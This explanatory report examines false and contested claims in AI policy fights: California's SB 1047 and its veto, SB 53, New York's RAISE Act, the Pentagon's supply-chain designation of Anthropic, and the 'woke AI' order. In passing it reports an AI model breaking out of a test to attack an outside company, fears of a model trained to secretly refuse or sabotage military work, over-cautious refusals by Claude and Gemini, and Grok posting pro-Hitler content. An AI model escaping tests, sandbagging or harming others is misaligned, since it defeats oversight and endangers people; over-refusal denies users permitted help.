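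For claims that were already spreading, he recommended detailed explanations and building agreement among experts. He also recommended "inoculation", which means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it, and used the rumour about vaccines and autism as his example. He advised against simple denials because they might strengthen the false belief, though they rarely do.

Events since then have only partly followed the tobacco pattern. Several heads of AI companies have themselves warned of the technology's dangers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said after the White House meeting that it has "very real risks". The argument against regulation now rests largely on cost and on China, and much of it is prediction, so fact-checkers would be of little use. Baum's reliance on employees also looks optimistic, since OpenAI reportedly neglected its staff's warnings. His hope that AI would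 stay out of party politics has held up better among voters. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by only two to six points on the main safety questions.

### Alarm from the safety side

Critics say that people who worry about AI spread unsupported claims too. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that excitement about superintelligence could mislead policymakers. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had earlier told audiences to doubt the assumptions behind AI safety work, and to be even more skeptical of the extreme claims and policies built on them. If the alarm is wrong, governments could adopt expensive measures that protect nobody, and people might later dismiss a sound warning.

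MIRI, a research institute that works on these dangers, answered in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) by going through the arguments for the core idea in detail. This reply is fair, because a claim that sounds extreme can be right, but it does not excuse advocates who present a prediction as certain. Baum, who took the danger seriously, pointed out that people deeply concerned about catastrophe may too easily accept claims that support their concern.

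The Hugging Face incident has since given advocates better evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated messages about AI risk as they heard them. In July, warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly persuasive to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the researchers described the hack instead, and both liberals and conservatives found catastrophic risk much more believable. Some conservative men still worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself.

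Engagious was looking for messages that would win support for safety rules, and it did not assign people to the two scripts at random. The script that argued for unrestrained AI also did badly, but it included many miraculous promises about health and the economy, so a better script might have reduced support for safety rules more. The incident is good evidence that a model can break out of a test and attack an outside company. Several people in the August groups were soon talking about The Terminator, but the incident is much weaker evidence that a future system could threaten human survival.

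## Did false claims defeat California's 2024 AI safety bill?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Opponents had falsely told startup founders that the bill could send them to jail for mistakes. They also made some fair criticisms, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

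### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. According to Wiener, no publicly released model was that large at the time. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

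Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours and let employees raise concerns with the state.

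For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Legislators amended the bill ten times, so a statement could be false about one version and nearly right about another. The biggest changes came in mid-August.

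| Subject | Text on 2 August 2024 | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Lying to the state about compliance | Perjury, a crime | Existing civil law on false documents |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | "A covered model", and any derivatives it controls | Only models and derivatives it controls |
| Minimum cost of fine-tuning before duties apply | None | $10 million |
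| When the attorney general can seek penalties | After a violation, even without harm | After harm or an imminent danger |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a new board |

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

In June 2024 Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, organised a letter from dozens of founders. They wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

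At that time the bill required a senior officer of each developer to certify compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, and to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that in California a person commits perjury only by stating as true something they know to be false. A developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

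The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, replied on 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct. He objected that officers would have to swear to judgements about the size and likelihood of harms that had never happened, and might face charges if they left one out. An honest omission would not have been perjury, but people can fear prosecution even when conviction is very unlikely. Ramaswamy also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. He cited research on financial reporting which found that, past a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

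The claim about jail was therefore false, but the worry about swearing to uncertain judgements was reasonable. Some critics mixed the two. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, describes an attacker who uses a model to write a phishing email, and suggests that the model's developer "might be investigated for perjury". An investigation is possible in almost any case, but the developer in this example had not lied to anyone.

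Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August. Brookings thought this might make little difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction.

### Proof that a model is safe

Opponents often claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called such certainty "virtually impossible". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a related objection in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Fortune, 6 August 2024). She wrote that the bill would hold developers liable for misuse even though they could not "predict every possible use of their model".

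The bill then required "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The claim that developers had to prove their models were safe was therefore false. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the duty covered a short list of extreme harms, not every use, and required only reasonable safeguards against them.

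The claim had been closer to the truth in the spring. An early draft from the California Legislature exempted a developer from many duties only if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. In April the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), called the certainty this required "impracticable". It also pointed out that developers had to decide whether a model was safe enough for the exemption before training it, when there was no model to test. In June an Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption.

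Li's objection was stronger on models that other people modify. The original developer remained responsible for a modified version until someone else had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune it, almost a third of the minimum for the original training. In its analysis for the June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted whether a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), whereas leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The committee supported the bill but responded to the problem only by letting the new regulator adjust the threshold from 2027, which left the problem in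 place until then.

The complaint about vagueness was fair too. Ramaswamy pointed out that the bill listed what "reasonable assurance" did not mean without defining the term. Brookings accepted that the phrase had less legal history than "reasonable care", which courts have applied for centuries. When legislators switched to "reasonable care" in August, they made the duty more predictable but probably less strict.

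### The shutdown duty and open-source AI

Anyone can download an open-source model and run it on their own computer, and the developer can't switch off those copies. A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy would in practice ban them from releasing large open-source models. Li thought SB 1047 was such a law, and wrote that its "kill switch will devastate the open-source community."

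Wiener had already replied to this objection in July, saying that the duty applied only to models in the developer's control and that legislators had recently amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". But the amended text was ambiguous. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, "a covered model" or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so downloaded copies outside the developer's control were apparently exempt. But the words "a covered model" had no such limit, and Ramaswamy read them as including models the developer didn't control.

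Brookings, which sided with Wiener on most points, called the text ambiguous. Wiener and the Assembly committee had both publicly said they meant the narrower reading, so a court might well have adopted it. But the problem Li and Ramaswamy raised was real. In August legislators resolved the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" to the words about covered models.

Even with that change, the bill might have discouraged some open-source releases. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open-source model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a company had not taken reasonable care if it released a dangerous model as open source. Supporters could see that as a benefit of the bill. The bill would have affected only models larger than any then available, so "devastate" was a disputed prediction that Li presented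 as certain.

Ramaswamy also warned that hackers could take over a shutdown mechanism. This was a reasonable engineering concern, though the committee had said developers could build the mechanism into the hardware that runs a model instead of into the model itself.

### Which companies the bill covered

According to Brookings, the most widespread false claim was that SB 1047 applied directly to small businesses, startups and academics. Ramaswamy wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. In fact, the bill counted people as developers only if they trained a covered model or did a very large amount of fine-tuning. Ramaswamy also counted three existing models above the limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that limit was for fine-tuning a covered model. The three models had exceeded it in their original training, for which the limit was 10²⁶.

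Wiener made mistakes as well. He wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups", but Ramaswamy could name startups that had raised well over $100 million to train models. Wiener also told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but according to Brookings, the bill allowed suits over negligent safety practices before any harm until it was amended in August. The two men also disagreed about companies outside California. Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, but Ramaswamy pointed out that its definition of a developer did not mention doing business there.

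### Did the false claims weaken the bill?

Researchers could test the effect of the autism claim by comparing MMR with other vaccines, and Swansea with the rest of Wales. There was only one SB 1047, so no such comparison is possible. But if the false claims mattered, the changes to the bill should have come after them and affected the parts that opponents had misdescribed.

In August 2024, Wiener removed the bill's perjury penalty, replaced its "reasonable assurance" standard and narrowed the shutdown duty. Brookings concluded that the false claim about proving safety had "likely played a role" in the change of standard. But opponents had also fairly criticized all three provisions, and those criticisms could have led to the same changes.

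Many of the other August amendments had nothing to do with these claims. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists 19 changes, including new rules for auditors and the removal of a requirement to publish uniform prices. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, described the changes as the result of productive conversations. Brookings considered the new limit on the attorney general's power to sue the most important change. Anthropic had asked for that limit, which did not depend on any false claim.

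Opposition to the bill also began before the jail claim spread. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed it since February, while startups became vocal only around the start of summer. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had addressed the false claims to founders, so the claims may have helped recruit the startups.

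Legislators still passed the bill easily. The state Senate had approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. At the end of August the Assembly passed it by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* and an earlier press release, both from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become weaker, which is consistent with the campaign against it having won over some senators.

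### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention jail, proof of safety, a shutdown switch or open-source software. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

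These are judgements about how to regulate and predictions about where the danger will come from. People can reasonably disagree with them, but they are not false statements about the bill. Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small models is almost the opposite of the claim that it would crush startups. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

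However, a politician's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. Newsom had mentioned a different worry at a technology conference on 17 September, twelve days before the veto, when he said the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. By then legislators had fixed the wording of the shutdown duty, so he was making a prediction and had not necessarily misread the bill. But his remark shows that the concern Li and Andreessen Horowitz had publicised had reached him.

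Commercial interests are another likely influence. Newsom opened the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If he wanted to keep them there, he had a reason to veto the bill whether or not anyone had lied about it. But the industry was divided. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in August that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

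Members of Congress from Newsom's own party also asked him to stop the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed it in a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight Californian members then urged a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and had a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). Their argument was mostly about priorities, but they also wrongly claimed that developers would have to follow testing guidance from NIST, the federal standards institute, that did not yet exist. The bill told developers only to consider such guidance. Its sponsors replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that developers did not have to follow the guidance and that NIST had published some in July.

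Some of these opponents relied on one another. *Lies and deception*, an essay critical of Andreessen Horowitz, describes how Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li and the members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter. Each endorsement made the opposition look stronger without adding evidence. Lovely adds in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the politicians mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Readers would have wanted to know about her financial interest, even though it does not make her arguments wrong.

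Newsom could also find eminent researchers on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, supported the bill, and Bengio (2024) called it "a positive and reasonable step". Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, thought the dispute exposed divisions within the AI community. Experts were divided over SB 1047, unlike over MMR, which some reporters wrongly presented as an even contest between experts.

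Public pressure probably did not cause Newsom's veto, since there is no sign that voters revolted against the bill. Wiener's office said that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support, but the results depended heavily on who commissioned them. A national YouGov poll commissioned by supporters found 78% in favour, while one commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against. These figures reflect the wording of the questions more than settled opinions, since few voters would have read the bill.

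Nobody outside the governor's office knows which arguments privately persuaded Newsom, or whether he would have signed the bill if its opponents had described it accurately. Even if he believed none of the false claims, they may have led more people to oppose the bill, and the number of opponents may have influenced him. But the industry's opposition, the split among researchers and the pressure from Congress would probably have been enough to defeat the bill without the false claims.

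### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state on regulating frontier models. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener used it as the basis for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The act is the source of California's incident-reporting rule.

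| Duty | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

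SB 53 also kept the plan for a public computing cluster that startups and academics could use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

The 2025 bill, SB 53, met less resistance, and *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, a 2025 article, suggests that this was partly because it was less severe. The objections also changed. OpenAI argued that AI companies should have to follow only federal standards, and Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some Californian bills might violate the constitutional limits on regulating trade between states. Neither objection depended on misdescribing the bill. Opponents therefore still had arguments against a bill without the perjury provision or the shutdown duty, which makes it less likely that false claims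 were the main source of opposition in 2024.

There is little public evidence yet on how well SB 53 works. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards promised in its own safety plan. OpenAI denied this. Before 2026 such a promise would have been voluntary, so the law has at least given critics a legal basis for holding companies to their plans. The state does not have to publish its first summary of reported incidents until 2027. The leading developers' continued presence in California does not disprove predictions that SB 1047 would have driven them out, because SB 53 left out the duties that companies had objected to most.

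One of the same claims was made about New York's RAISE Act. Its sponsors limited it to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that it might pose a risk to smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes replied that he had designed it not to apply to them. Critics also predicted that companies would stop offering their best models in New York. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The signed law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

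Because of the veto, the duty to publish safety plans and report incidents took effect in California about a year later than it would have. The changes to the perjury penalty and the shutdown wording were ordinary revisions, and the new shutdown wording was better. Losing compulsory audits and the duty of reasonable care was more serious, because California still had neither in December 2026. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026. The outside audits promised in the White House accord are voluntary.

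## Have claims that AI safeguards are harmful reduced their use?

Opponents of SB 1047 said the proposed law would do harm. In two other American disputes, officials said that safeguards developers were already using were harmful. In a July 2025 order, the president blamed developers for building political bias into their models. In 2026 the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's control over its Claude models made the company a national security risk. Both claims were partly true, and the government acted on both.

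### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses it forbids other customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon (officially the Department of War) did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

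That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording. In his memorandum he also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

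Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The government later conceded that the order to contractors had no basis in law.

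### How much of the security claim was true

Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But evidence before Judge Rita Lin in California showed that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. On 17 March Michael still told the court that such interference was "reasonably likely". His next statement, a week later, omitted the claim, and government lawyers eventually said that access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

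Their remaining argument was that Anthropic, which trains each new version of Claude, could in principle train a future one to refuse military work or do it badly, and that the Pentagon's tests might not catch this. Anthropic does have this kind of influence. The appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), notes that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the CDC found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

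But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It had no evidence that Anthropic was planning sabotage. The government presented sabotage as a risk, so this part of the claim was a prediction, though very little evidence supported it.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company for permission to make exceptions to the two bans. If so, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during an operation.

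The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms without believing anything false. Hegseth called the company's worries "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer had filed a brief for the government. But Lawfare, a legal publication, also accepted that Claude raised some concerns about supplier reliability, even though it thought the designation went beyond what the law allowed. These are good reasons to buy from another supplier. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so.

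### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth used two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
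| Ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin held that the first law targets hidden sabotage, not contract terms that a company states openly. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile" press comments as one reason its risk level had risen. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

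The appeals court's majority held that the second law is broader and requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but thought it enough that the company shapes what Claude will and won't do. They considered a remote off switch irrelevant, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic will train them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage", and she took "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, which does not describe a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

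The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. But Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against speech, while the majority concluded that it was responding to a refused contract term. Neither ruling decided whether banning the two uses makes the country less safe.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's online court record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to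 take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban.

### Who stopped using Claude

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the government's central purchasing agency and others had stopped or suspended their use of it. They said they were following the president's directive, so their staff did not need to believe the sabotage claims. An Anthropic business partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. On 26 March, Lin suspended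 the measures challenged in her court, which limited the immediate damage.

The Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days, or by early September. It also cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic, and OpenAI made a deal to supply the military, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. There appear to be no public figures on how much military work has moved from Claude to other models.

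Anthropic has kept its two bans, but they apply only where people use Claude. They therefore cover less of one very large customer's AI use than before, though how much less is unknown.

The false claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model probably explains little of this. Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" in January, before anyone at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic, and he could have dropped Claude over that demand alone. The security argument mattered more for contractors, because the designation barred them from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which an ordinary change of supplier would not have done.

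The bans are meant to prevent wrongful killings by autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of innocent people. No public evidence shows that either has happened because the Pentagon replaced Claude, but this is weak reassurance because the military keeps most such uses secret and the change is only months old. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, which would be a serious loss but not the kind of harm the bans are meant to prevent.

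### Did other developers loosen their terms?

Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. The fear is reasonable, because the Pentagon had just shown what could happen to a company that refused. But no developer appears to have said publicly that it dropped a safeguard because of the designation, and a company that had dropped one would have little reason to announce it.

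Some of Anthropic's competitors may have had fewer safeguards to drop. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the government's business, so his opinion is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

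Developers had been relaxing their rules on military use for years before anyone called Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and its executives wrote about a global competition for leadership in AI. Anthropic made its largest concession in autumn 2025, when it agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon. Demand from a large customer and rivalry between companies and countries are enough to explain these changes.

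### The evidence of political bias

In his post of 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He had made a similar charge against AI models in general on 23 July 2025, when he signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order said that efforts to promote diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) were distorting models' output.

The order's best example did happen. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races, and sometimes refused to draw white people. Google had tuned it to show a range of people to avoid the stereotypes of earlier image generators. The company admitted that it had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and restored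 the feature about six months later.

Researchers had also found a political lean in written answers. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most of the chatbots scored left of centre. Models without the extra training that turns them into assistants scored close to the centre, which suggests that the lean comes from that training. However, these models often gave incoherent answers, so their scores mean less.

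In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left, and asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived lean. These perceptions are a reasonable measure of whether a product seems fair, but a worse measure of whether an answer is accurate, since the facts on some questions favour one side.

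The bias charge was therefore well-founded for Gemini's images and partly supported for chatbots in general. The order also called DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", a much stronger claim for which it had no evidence. Not all safeguards are political. A model's refusal to help with a nerve agent favours no party. A model can also lean left without any safeguard, because of the text it learned from or the people who rated its answers.

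### What the order required and what changed

Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and are neutral. In particular, developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Suppliers can comply by disclosing things like their instructions to the model and their test results. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the rules, it can charge the supplier for removing the model. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

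These rules cover only federal purchases, although a developer may find it simpler to train one model for everybody. They do not require anyone to remove safeguards against weapons, crime or hacking.

Developers have since paid more public attention to bias. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less political bias than their predecessors on its own test, and Anthropic published a test of even-handedness the following month. But some of the change came before the order. In April 2025 Meta said that its new Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier version. This drop in one kind of refusal was an improvement if the questions were harmless.

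No published study appears to have tested whether the order weakened any other safeguard. But at least one developer, Anthropic, made its biology safeguards stricter with Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, which both appeared after the order and after the Pentagon dispute began.

The clearest harm from loosening a safeguard because of concerns about political bias came two weeks before the order. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, had long complained that AI models were too "woke". In early July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions to loosen its restrictions on politically incorrect statements. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". The company removed the posts, apologised and blamed instructions that had been active for 16 hours. Musk's complaint had some basis, since there is evidence that AI models lean to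 the left, but xAI's remedy was careless. The harm was offensive speech, which users noticed at once and xAI could quickly stop. On 14 July the Pentagon still announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, including xAI.
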